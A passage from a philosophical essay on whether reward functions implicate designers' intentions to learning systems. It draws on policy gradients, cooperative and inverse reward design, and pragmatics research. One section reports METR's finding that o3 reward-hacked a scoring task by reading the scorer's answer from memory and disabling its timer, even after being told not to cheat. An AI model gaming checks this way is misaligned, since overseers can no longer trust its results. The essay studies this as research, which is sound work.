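Suppose a policy with a single weight θ turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise turns right. At θ = 0, the probability of turning left is 1/2. If the policy turns left, the gradient is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 10, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 1/2 = 0.5, and the probability of turning left next time rises to about 0.62. A reward of 1 would have raised that probability to only 0.51, and a reward of −10 would have lowered it to 0.38.

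The policy's only input here is the state, while the reward of 10 changes the weight between decisions. A reward of 1 with a step size of 1 would have changed the weight by the same amount, so no one could tell from the trained policy which number the designer chose.

In a longer episode, the algorithm can use the total reward as R for every action. A boat that scored well in the lagoon tends to repeat all the turns it made there, including those that didn't affect the score.

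The lever objection therefore applies to policy gradients as it did to Q-learning, but they add a further difficulty. Grice's audience has to both receive the utterance and change its behaviour, as the driver does when the policeman waves. Policy gradients split these roles between the algorithm, which receives the reward and only multiplies by it, and the policy, which changes its behaviour but doesn't receive the reward.

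Some policies do receive the reward as an input. If a game displays the score and the policy takes in the whole screen, the score reaches it as part of the picture, but the update would work the same way if someone covered that corner of the screen. An engineer can also deliberately feed the last reward back to the policy. A designer who did this and expected the policy to infer from those numbers what she wanted would at least have a possible audience, although the update rule doesn't require the policy to receive the reward or infer anything from it.

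### Turner's argument and the replies

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued from this equation that reward is not the optimisation target, as *Two notions of a goal* reports. He meant that a trained system does not in general aim at reward, and he was writing about policy-gradient methods that do not plan ahead with a model of the environment.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens whatever led it to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. Nothing in the equation adds an interest in the button. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, a policy that heads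 for red things does as well as one that seeks reward.

Turner also denies that a reward function expresses how good different outcomes are. He thinks designers should choose rewards based on the habits those rewards will produce in the learner. That fits the shaping examples, in which a designer could change the numbers drastically without changing what she wanted.

If Turner is right, no message reached the boat's policy, and the points simply produced a habit of circling. It would then be wrong to say that the boat missed an implied instruction or that it obeyed a literal one, because even a literal listener receives a message.

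Some critics think that Turner's argument covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. It also asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. The objection is most convincing for systems that plan. A system that predicts the reward from each course of action and picks the one with the highest uses reward as its criterion when it acts.

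*Two notions of a goal* also distinguishes learning from acting. An agent whose training has ended only acts, so one can ask what it pursues without mentioning that training. People, by contrast, keep learning while they act.

Turner has since conceded that reinforcement learning could strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward from the start, because the model has already learned about rewards from text. He had not allowed for this in 2022. He still distinguishes a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake from one that finds unintended ways to pass a task, and he thinks the evidence from language models so far shows only the second.

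This dispute is about what trained systems pursue, and settling it would not settle whether they are an audience. Grice's greedy visitor runs after the pound note because he wants it, but his host has not told him anything. A planner that maximises predicted reward could be in the same position. To count as an audience, it would have to take the reward as a sign of what somebody wants. Turner's concession therefore matters more here than Gwern's objection, because a model trained on text about rewards and their designers has information it could use to infer why someone chose this reward.

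### Models that can tell what a sender wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models track what a person is trying to do by sending a message. Kwon mainly contrasts people who share something they made because they want it recognised with people who want it evaluated. The messages come in pairs that differ only in their openings. In one pair, both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One sender is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share such things, while the other asks the model to be blunt about its flaws.

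Kwon built 120 messages from 60 objects and recorded each model's internal activations just before it began its reply. Kwon then trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to identify from those activations which kind of sender had written the message. The training used seven of the eight wordings of each intent and the test used the eighth, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising phrases. A classifier based only on the words of the message got 48% right on this test, which is no better than guessing. The probe got 100% in all six of the main models, which came from four families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

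A second test comes closer to implicature, because the sender never mentions a preference. Someone who says the object is a birthday present for their mother presumably wants it appreciated, while someone who says it is going in a portfolio presumably wants it criticised. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, against 65% for the classifier that used only words. The higher baseline shows that the answer was partly predictable from the wording. To check whether the probe was merely detecting warmth, Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, where it was still right 63% to 83% of the time across the two models.

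The models did not always act on the information. Kwon counted a reply as following the intent of the first kind of sender if it gave no unrequested feedback. Kwon then "steered" each model by adding a probe-derived direction to its activations while it wrote, and counted these replies again.

| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
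| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models showed a clear gap between what the probe could find and what the model did. The other three mostly gave the sender what they wanted without intervention. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised it to 93%, nearly as high as steering did. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, because the model responded by offering more help.

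Some of Kwon's other results make the steering harder to interpret. When Kwon steered the two smaller Qwen models while they answered people who had asked for criticism, most of the criticism disappeared too. For a different pair of intents, wanting support and wanting help, the probe still identified the intent better than the words did, but random directions changed the models' behaviour about as much as the learned one. The evidence for a gap between representing an intent and acting on it is also strongest when the opening of the message signals the preference fairly openly. When the model had to infer the preference from context, Kwon claims only that the model represents it.

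A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about the sender's intent. Grice sets a stronger condition, that the audience recognise the intention and respond because of it. The steering results are some evidence that the models can use the information, at least for one pair of intents. Kwon worked alone, tested open models no larger than 32 billion parameters, and used messages written for the study, none of which was a reward. Still, after these results it would be hard to argue that language models, like the boat's policy, have no means of recognising what a person wants.

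### Exploits that o3 disowned

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers tasks with automatic scoring, which are closer to reinforcement learning. METR is an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program instead searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the scorer's means of measuring how long the work took.

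METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits did fit the user's intention. METR contrasts these models with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played, and so could not have known that it was exploiting anything.

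Access to the scoring code did not make o3 more faithful to the task. In tests of an earlier version, METR found exploits in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench tasks, where the model could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to get around and may have given the model the idea, but notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that the software around the model was different. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of reading the code.

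For one RE-Bench task, METR also added instructions to the prompt, telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned an exploit in most of the 20 runs with each instruction. If o3 had only missed an implication, stating it outright should have helped. It must have failed for another reason, perhaps because it wasn't willing enough to go along with the user.

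These results are good evidence that a model like o3 can be addressed, because on many tasks it could say what the user wanted. They don't show that a reward was ever addressed to it. METR wrote the task instructions for the model to read, but the scoring function was there to compute a score. A model that reads the scoring function here is like someone who reads a letter meant for another person. He may understand it perfectly, and even grasp what its writer was hinting at, though the hints were meant for someone else.

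METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and treats the exploits as evidence of what o3 had learned to do in training, where higher scores did bring reward. When o3 judged that its plan went against the user's intention, it had access to the whole task description, so we cannot infer from its answers what it could have worked out from the scoring function alone.

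A designer could fairly easily make such a model an audience. If she knows it will read her scoring code, she can write it a comment there, or choose a function that would show a sensible reader what she wants. But the model would learn what she wants by reading the code, while the reward signal would change the model's weights whether or not the model understood her.

### Colleagues who read the code

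Programmers often say that they write programs for people to read as well as for machines to run. This applies to reward functions too, since colleagues have to check, maintain and extend them. A designer who sends a reward function to a colleague for review has an audience in Grice's full sense. They share the purpose of getting the function right, and she expects her colleague to ask why she wrote each line as she did.

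Suppose her function for a racing game includes the line `finish_bonus = 0`, and the code adds this bonus to the reward when the boat finishes. Adding zero never changes a reward, so the learner would develop exactly the same way if she removed the bonus. But her colleague can learn something from it, because she would hardly have kept a bonus that does nothing unless she had considered rewarding the finish. He may conclude that she decided against it, or that she left the setting for someone to try. The literal content of the line is only that the bonus is zero, and she may well have implicated what he concludes.

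A reward's name can also suggest something to a reader. If a designer calls the points for hitting targets `progress_reward`, she suggests that hitting targets goes with moving along the course. Renaming them `target_points` removes that suggestion without changing any of the rewards.

The suggestion in `progress_reward` is an unusual implicature because it depends on the choice of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a conversational implicature normally belongs to what someone says and survives rewording, a property Grice calls nondetachability. In one exception, someone who is asked for the English name of a bird replies "This is a widgeon", which implicates that the name is "widgeon". Saying the same thing in German would not implicate this.

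A learner that receives only the effects of the numbers can't pick up anything that depends on names, comments or the layout of the code, because a different program could compute the same rewards without them. As a rough test, an implicature could reach such a learner only if it survived every rewriting of the function that keeps the rewards the same.

METR's examples show people reading code in this way, though the code was written by o3 and is not a reward function. o3 put a description above the program that took the scorer's answer. It called the program an "Ultra-fast solution for the Kaggle scorer" and explained that the program skips the work if it can find the precomputed answer. The description doesn't affect how the program runs, but a human reader can learn from it what the program is for. METR says an exploit can be easy to recognise when a model explains its strategy like this,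 but recognising one can otherwise take familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code.

A reward function can therefore carry implicatures for reviewers and none for the learner. This may be why the comparison with conversation seems natural. People who discuss the CoastRunners boat know that the game is a race, so they read its scoring rule as a colleague of the designers would, and find it obvious that the points were supposed to stand for racing. If the designers had shown reviewers the rule before training, they could fairly have said "you know what we meant" to a reviewer who pretended not to see this, but they can't fairly say it to a policy that never saw the rule.

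### Whether an implicature needs a hearer

An implicature can exist even if the hearer misses it. The handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* distinguishes meaning something from communicating it, which requires the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention.

Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, argues that what a speaker intended still counts as an implicature if her addressee missed it, as long as she made her intention available to her audience. Bianchi also argues that anything an addressee infers but the speaker did not intend is not an implicature. A reviewer who notices that a reward function has no penalty for circling might conclude that the designer doesn't mind circling. If she had never thought about it, his inference about her code may be useful, but she has not implicated that she doesn't mind circling.

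We can use Bianchi's condition to tell when a learner has missed an implicature. The OpenAI team did not make its wish for a finished race available to the boat's policy, which had no way of receiving it. A team that writes "finish the race" in a language model's instructions makes the wish available by stating it outright. In an intermediate case, a designer tells a language model that the task is a boat race and adds only that it will earn points for hitting targets. She doesn't mention finishing, but she can expect the model to infer it. If the model circles in a lagoon, it may well have missed or ignored an implicature, but the implicature came from her description of the task.

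Some utterances have no addressee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who write in a diary or practise a speech in an empty room, and a railway employee who reads out the departures without caring whether any passenger believes her. They all seem to mean something, but Grice's 1957 definition requires an intention to affect an audience, which they lack. Grice replied in 1969 that someone with no audience present may still intend to affect a future or merely possible one, and Stephen Schiffer developed this reply. For example, the diarist may be writing for her future self, and the person practising a speech may be addressing the people he expects to face tomorrow.

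Schiffer also suggested that some of these utterances have meaning only in an extended sense, derived from ordinary cases. On this view, the announcer's words mean that the London train leaves at four because people who say them usually mean that. William Alston doubted that this works for all the examples and that it is a good way to defend a definition. Schiffer's suggestion would be even harder to apply to rewards, because there is no established practice of giving a learner 10 points to mean that it should finish a race.

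Grice's reply applies to a designer who works alone and shows her code to nobody. She may still write `finish_bonus = 0` for a possible reader, such as a future colleague or herself after a long break. She might also imagine a learner that understands games and would see at once what the points are for. An imagined audience can give her act a meaning, but it can't make the actual learner responsible for grasping it, just as a cleaner who walks in on someone practising a wedding speech hasn't misunderstood the toast if he doesn't raise a glass.

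Wayne Davis thinks that Grice should not have tied meaning to audiences. Speaks (2008) explains in *Davis' neo-Gricean theory* that there seems to be no single kind of effect on an audience that speakers intend whenever they mean something. Davis still thinks that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, but he looks for intentions other than affecting an audience. In his Stanford entry on implicature, to implicate something is to express a belief in a particular way. Hearers have to infer what a speaker implicated, but their inferences don't create the implicature.

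The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Davis's *Meaning, Expression, and Thought* quotes his charge that Grice "wrongly assumed" that meaning is the attempt to communicate. The reviewer accepts the narrower claim that not all speaker meaning is such an attempt. Ray Buchanan raised objections to Davis's theory, Davis replied, and Zeman (2014), in *Meaning, Expression and Extremely Strong Evidence*, then offered a new case to strengthen the criticism.

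The two accounts treat speech to infants and machines differently. After a terrible night, a father says to his newborn, "Well, you slept beautifully." A driver whose car won't start tells it, "Oh, brilliant." Neither expects to be understood. Grice could say that the father is speaking for his own amusement or for anyone who might be listening. On an account like Davis's, the speakers don't need an audience, because both express a belief by saying something else and so implicate it whether or not anyone could hear. A designer might likewise express a belief about racing by choosing the CoastRunners score, even though her learner can't recognise that belief.

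She would still have to be expressing that belief through her choice, not merely acting on it. The driver's words express how she feels, but if she silently turns the key again, she is only trying to start the car. Choosing a reward to train an agent looks more like turning the key.

Davis's account also gives little support to the claim that the boat missed an implicature. It allows more implicatures because it doesn't require a hearer, but only a hearer can miss one. For example, the car that wouldn't start could not misunderstand the driver's sarcasm, and the baby could not take offence.

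## Whether reward-giving is a cooperative exchange

On Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature by presuming that the speaker is cooperating. Critics object that training by reward is not a cooperative exchange. This could mean that the designer isn't cooperating, that the learner doesn't presume that she is, or that the learner doesn't share her purpose. Only the presumption is among Grice's conditions, and a speaker can implicate something even if she isn't cooperating and the hearer doesn't share her purpose.

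*Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, 2009) discusses a legal case which shows that a speaker can implicate something without cooperating. At a bankruptcy hearing for his film company, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston had also had a personal Swiss account for several years. His answer implied that he hadn't, but only because people normally presume that a reply answers the question. A court convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because he had implied the falsehood without stating it.

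If the hearer stops presuming that the speaker is cooperative, he no longer draws the inference. Franke and colleagues imagine that one of them claims to be on a diet but, with crumbs on his face, admits to eating some of the office cookies. His colleague knows he would never admit to eating them all, so the colleague doesn't conclude that any were left for the others.

The hearer doesn't have to share the speaker's purpose, though, only recognise it. Suppose a woman tells her flatmate that the bins go out tonight. If he sees that she wants him to take them out but stays on the sofa, she has still implicated a request.

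A designer usually wants her system to work, and a system that only maximises reward doesn't share that goal. Neither fact settles whether she has implicated anything to it.

### A purpose beyond the score

The critics' objection is more serious when we try to work out the implicature as Grice does. A passer-by who tells a driver about a garage implicates that it is open, because the driver needs petrol and a closed garage would be no use. To get from "hitting targets earns points" to "finish the race", a listener likewise needs a purpose that the scoring rule alone does not satisfy.

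A pure reward maximiser has no such purpose. It aims only at the highest total, and the scoring rule gives it all the information it needs about what earns points. Nothing about the rule seems odd given that aim, so the maximiser never starts to work out whether the designer also wants a race.

One reply is that a hearer can work out an implicature by knowing the speaker's purpose, without sharing it. A maximiser that understood people well could work out that the designer wanted a race and still circle in the lagoon, like the flatmate on the sofa. METR's results suggest that o3 sometimes did something similar, since it could describe an exploit as contrary to the user's intention. If the designer implicated something, it remains implicated even if the system disregards it.

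But Grice also requires the speaker to think that the hearer can work out what she implicates. A designer can't think this if she believes that her learner responds only to the number. The reply therefore helps when a designer addresses a language model expecting it to understand her, but it doesn't help with the CoastRunners agent.

There is also less reason to presume cooperation in training than in conversation. Franke and colleagues argue that speakers are self-interested and tend to cooperate because giving useful information raises their standing, while hearers can turn to someone else if a speaker wastes their time. A learner can't turn to another designer if its reward is badly written. The designer still has an incentive to take care, because a bad reward will leave her with a system that doesn't work. But this only gives her a reason to choose a reward that produces good behaviour,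 whether or not it would reveal her aims to an intelligent reader.

### Inferences between opponents

Game theorists also reply that hearers can draw something like implicatures even from opponents. Franke and colleagues imagine someone using a bumper sticker slogan, "Most Israelis voted for peace", in an argument about who is to blame for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The hearer infers that not all Israelis did, which the speaker would rather he didn't notice because it weakens her case. He can infer this without presuming that she is trying to help him, because "all" would have made a stronger argument and she would have used it if it had been true.

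They analyse such cases as persuasion games, in which the speaker can be vague but can't lie. In the simplest version, the speaker is of high or low quality. She wants the hearer to think her quality is high, and he wants to know the truth. She can say "high", if it is true, or "high or low", which is always true.

A vague message need not reveal a low-quality speaker. If most speakers are of high quality, all speakers can stay vague, and the hearer's best policy is to believe "high" every time. Franke and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the hearer is occasionally too tired to reason, takes the message literally and picks at random from the possibilities it leaves open. If this happens one time in ten, a high-quality speaker who stays vague has a 5% chance of being taken for a low-quality one, a risk she avoids by saying "high". Only low-quality speakers then have a reason to be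 vague, so the vague message reveals their low quality. On a scale with more levels, the same reasoning applies one level at a time, starting from the top.

In another of their examples, a hearer infers that the speaker isn't cooperating. A asks where C lives, and B, who obviously knows, says "somewhere in the South of France". A concludes that B doesn't want to tell him. The linguist Robyn Carston argues that Grice's scheme can't produce this inference, because it must end with an interpretation on which the speaker is cooperating. Franke and colleagues model the case with C living in either Cannes or Nice. The hearer gets 1 for naming the right town and 0.7 for correctly concluding that B won't say. If B names the town whenever she is willing to, a vague answer means that she isn't. Guessing would then give A only 0.5 on average, so he does better to conclude that B won't say and stop asking.

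Franke and colleagues leave open whether to call these inferences implicatures. On Bianchi's view, the inference from the bumper sticker isn't an implicature, because the speaker didn't intend it. But the examples weaken the claim that a hearer needs an accepted purpose to reason beyond the literal message. He can reason from what he knows of the speaker's preferences, the other things she could have said and the penalty for lying. The boat's policy had no information about any of these, so it still had no way to infer that the team wanted a race.

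### A payoff that only the human knows

Engineers could also avoid the objection by building the designer's purpose into the machine. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) compare the problem with one from economics, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee whose own desires may conflict with the employer's interests. They argue that an artificial agent's aims, by contrast, depart from the designer's only because it lacks her knowledge of what she wants.

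Their model is a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and one reward function pays them both:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the human cares about. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching her. Because they share a payoff, she gains by teaching it and it gains by learning, although neither is written into the rules of the game. The robot also doesn't adopt her desires as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

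In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she were working alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would infer she strongly preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

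| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of both | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 to tell the robot something worth 4.1. When she and the robot play this game optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Working alone, she would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

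This looks much like implicature. The human expects the robot to recognize that she chose to make the paperclip and staple with the robot in mind, and the two share a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in simulations where a human steered a robot around a grid. On 500 random sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the rewards than demonstrations that only maximized reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger versions of the game without assuming that the human is perfectly rational. In these solutions, the human still taught, and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

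However, the human in this game communicates through her actions and never gives the robot a finished reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that it is better to build machines that provably learn the right purpose over time than to give them a fixed one. They offer their game as an alternative to ordinary reward-giving, so it can't show that ordinary reward-giving is cooperative. The best arrangement also assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in practice.

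### Helpful speakers who break the maxims

Even if the designer and machine shared a payoff, the designer might not observe Grice's maxims. *Gricean equilibria in a general signaling game* examines whether the maxims of Quality and Quantity follow from rationality and common interest. Most formal accounts don't test this, because they let the speaker send only true messages. In this paper's game, the speaker can send any message, and both players do best when the hearer guesses her beliefs exactly.

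Suppose the speaker could have any degree of confidence that all the cookies are gone. If she follows the maxims, she says "all" only when she is certain and "some" otherwise. So when she says "all", the hearer guesses that she is 100% sure. If speakers who aren't certain are 50% sure on average, he guesses 50% when she says "some".

Now suppose a speaker is 95% sure. Under one of the payoffs the paper considers, both players lose 2(p − q)² when the hearer guesses q and the speaker's confidence is p. If she says "some", the loss is 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. If she says "all", it is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. She helps the hearer more by saying "all", although she doesn't know that it is true. In this example, every speaker who is more than 75% sure but not certain should break the maxim of Quality.

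The paper proves a general version of this. If the payoff changes smoothly with the players' beliefs, and speakers sometimes use each word, following the maxims can be stable only if speakers are never nearly certain without being fully certain, which is an unnatural restriction. Cooperation and the maxims don't always conflict, since the maxims do hold in a simpler game where the speaker always knows whether all the cookies are gone. But someone who presumes a common interest needs further assumptions before concluding that the speaker is being truthful and informative.

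Speakers can break the maxims much more often if they care about what the listener does. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated a listener who chose one of three objects. Each object's value was the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The speaker knew these values and could send one message, true or false, about a single feature, such as "circles are worth 2". The researchers compared speakers with three aims, averaging over the 84 possible sets of three objects.

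| What the speaker aimed at | True messages | Listener's reward from this choice | Average reward if the listener reused the message for all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Choice of the best object | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Highest expected reward | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speakers who aimed at good choices more than doubled the listener's immediate reward, mostly by exaggerating or saying false things. Their messages did slightly worse than true ones when the listener applied them to other sets of objects. When the speaker who aimed at the highest expected reward considered a wider range of future choices, she became more truthful.

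A reward designer is more like these speakers than like a speaker who wants to give the listener accurate beliefs, because she chooses numbers for the behaviour they will produce. The shaping rewards and the penalty for thirst worked without describing what anyone valued. So a machine could correctly assume that its designer is helpful and still make a mistake by treating her numbers as a sincere report of her values.

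### Working out how far ahead a speaker is looking

A listener can do better by modelling this kind of helpfulness explicitly. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, imagine a guide who advises a tourist on picking mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth 1". Their model speaker chooses whatever maximises the tourist's reward over a horizon of H mushroom patches, starting with the one in front of them:

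U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future).

U(present) is the reward the tourist can expect in this patch after hearing the advice, and U(future) is the average reward in patches the guide can't see. Only the present patch counts when H = 1, but the future has three-quarters of the weight when H = 4. Instructions work best for a tourist who will visit one patch, but they give little information about the next one, so a guide thinking further ahead prefers descriptions.

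The listener reverses this reasoning by calculating how likely a guide would be to give this advice under each combination of horizon and mushroom values. An instruction makes a short horizon more likely, so the listener infers little from it about other mushrooms. A description suggests a longer horizon and supports broader conclusions.

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues asked people to act as guides. After excluding those who failed comprehension or attention checks, they had 99 participants. Each advised 28 tourists who were going to visit one, two or four patches, for a total of 2,772 pieces of advice. Nearly all the participants used both instructions and descriptions, but they favoured instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips.

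A literal listener that followed this advice earned an average of 0.79 in future patches. A listener that inferred the horizon along with the values earned 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 earned by one that knew the true horizon. A listener that always assumed a short horizon earned 0.83, and one that always assumed a long horizon earned 0.91. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, an earlier paper by the same authors, had found in simulations that assuming too long a horizon could be worse than listening literally. With real advice, both fixed assumptions did better on average than literal listening.

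These listeners were right to presume cooperation, because the researchers had told the participants to choose the most helpful message. The participants were also more truthful than the model predicted, regularly giving a true description when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more. The messages were words with literal meanings that the listener already knew. The study is good evidence that a machine can learn more from helpful people by considering why they said what they did, but it doesn't show whether someone who sets a numeric reward is speaking to the machine in this way.

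### Mistaking someone at work for a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the consequences of a robot misjudging whether a human is teaching it. They distinguish a literal human, who acts only to earn reward, from a pedagogic human, who acts so that a watching robot can learn what the rewards are. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic.

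In their opening example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, whereas a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If walking on the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially gives the two rules equal probability, and then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot assumes she would do this with probability 1/2 if grass is allowed and 1 if it isn't, so it calculates a 1/3 chance that grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot calculates a zero chance, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If she was just walking to work, the pedagogic robot is now certain of something that may well be false. Its reasoning has the same form as the inference from "some" to "not all".

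Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a literal human for a teacher is never the better of the two possible mistakes. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and U the payoff they share. In any game with a shared payoff,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best partner for a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human adjusts her behaviour to help the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. A literal robot paired with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human.

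They then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each tile colour (orange, purple or cyan) was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty per step, which gave eight possible reward functions. Every point earned the participant two cents. In the literal condition, only the participant's own moves counted. In the pedagogic condition, the experimenters told participants that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that participants would also receive that person's points as a bonus. The robots had to identify the right reward function from each participant's moves.

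As the theory predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot showed no measurable benefit even with people who were trying to teach. It did slightly worse with them than the literal robot did, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the reason seems to be that people don't teach as the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model fit 89.7% of people in the literal condition better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of those in the pedagogic condition better. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Giving the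 robot a more accurate model of how people behave didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behavior better and still be worse at inferring what they want.

The study gives grounds for caution about treating someone's choice as a message when she may have made it for another reason. It doesn't suggest that a machine should simply maximise whatever number it receives, because the participants gave demonstrations rather than reward functions, and both robots tried to infer what was wanted.

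A robot that treated the choice of the CoastRunners score as a lesson could make the same mistake as the robot watching the pavement. It would reason that a teacher who wanted the race finished would have added a bonus for finishing, and since there was none, it could become confident that finishing didn't matter. If it assumed instead that the team had picked a score they expected to work, the missing bonus would be much weaker evidence, and the robot could still allow that they wanted a race.

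## The training environment as context

Inverse reward design is the most detailed attempt to find a reward's missing context in its training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for. A robot would be applying this idea if it assumed that the CoastRunners team had picked a score they expected to work.

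In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target across open ground. She expects Rob to meet grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and for keeping off the grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob comes to lava, which is new to Alice's terrain software. The software gives the lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximises her reward may drive straight into it.

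Alice tested Rob only on ground without lava, where a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. If Rob knows this, it can infer that she may well want it to avoid lava, even though her reward doesn't penalise lava.

### A model of the designer

The method assumes that the designer is more likely to choose a proxy reward that produces better behaviour in the training environment, judged by what she really wants.

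To state this exactly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each path ξ that the robot could take by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass and on dirt. A list of weights w gives the value of each feature, and the path's total reward w·φ(ξ) is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The intended objective has weights w*, the proxy has weights w̃, and M̃ is the training environment without any rewards. The probability that the designer chooses w̃ is

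P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*·φ(ξ) ] ).

The expectation averages over the paths she expects the robot to take in M̃ if w̃ is its reward. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always picking the best one. The proxy's numbers affect the right-hand side only by determining which paths the robot takes.

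The robot knows w̃ and has to infer w*, so it inverts the formula with Bayes' rule:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp( β · w·φ̃ ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior probability for the weights w, and φ̃ is the average of the features along the paths that the chosen proxy produces in training. The normalising constant Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) compares how well this proxy serves the weights w with how well the alternatives would.

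Their analogy between designer and speaker enters the mathematics through Z(w). This term takes into account the rewards that the designer could have written, just as the inference from "some" to "not all" takes into account that the speaker could have said "all".

### Lava on and off the training map

Suppose Rob thinks lava is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. Alice can write one of two proxies, which are identical except that one ignores lava and the other penalises it. She writes the one that ignores lava, and β is 1.

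If the training map has no lava, both proxies send Rob along the same path. They serve Alice equally well whatever she thinks of lava, so she chooses each with probability 1/2. Rob learns nothing about lava from her choice, and his probability that lava is harmless stays at 0.5.

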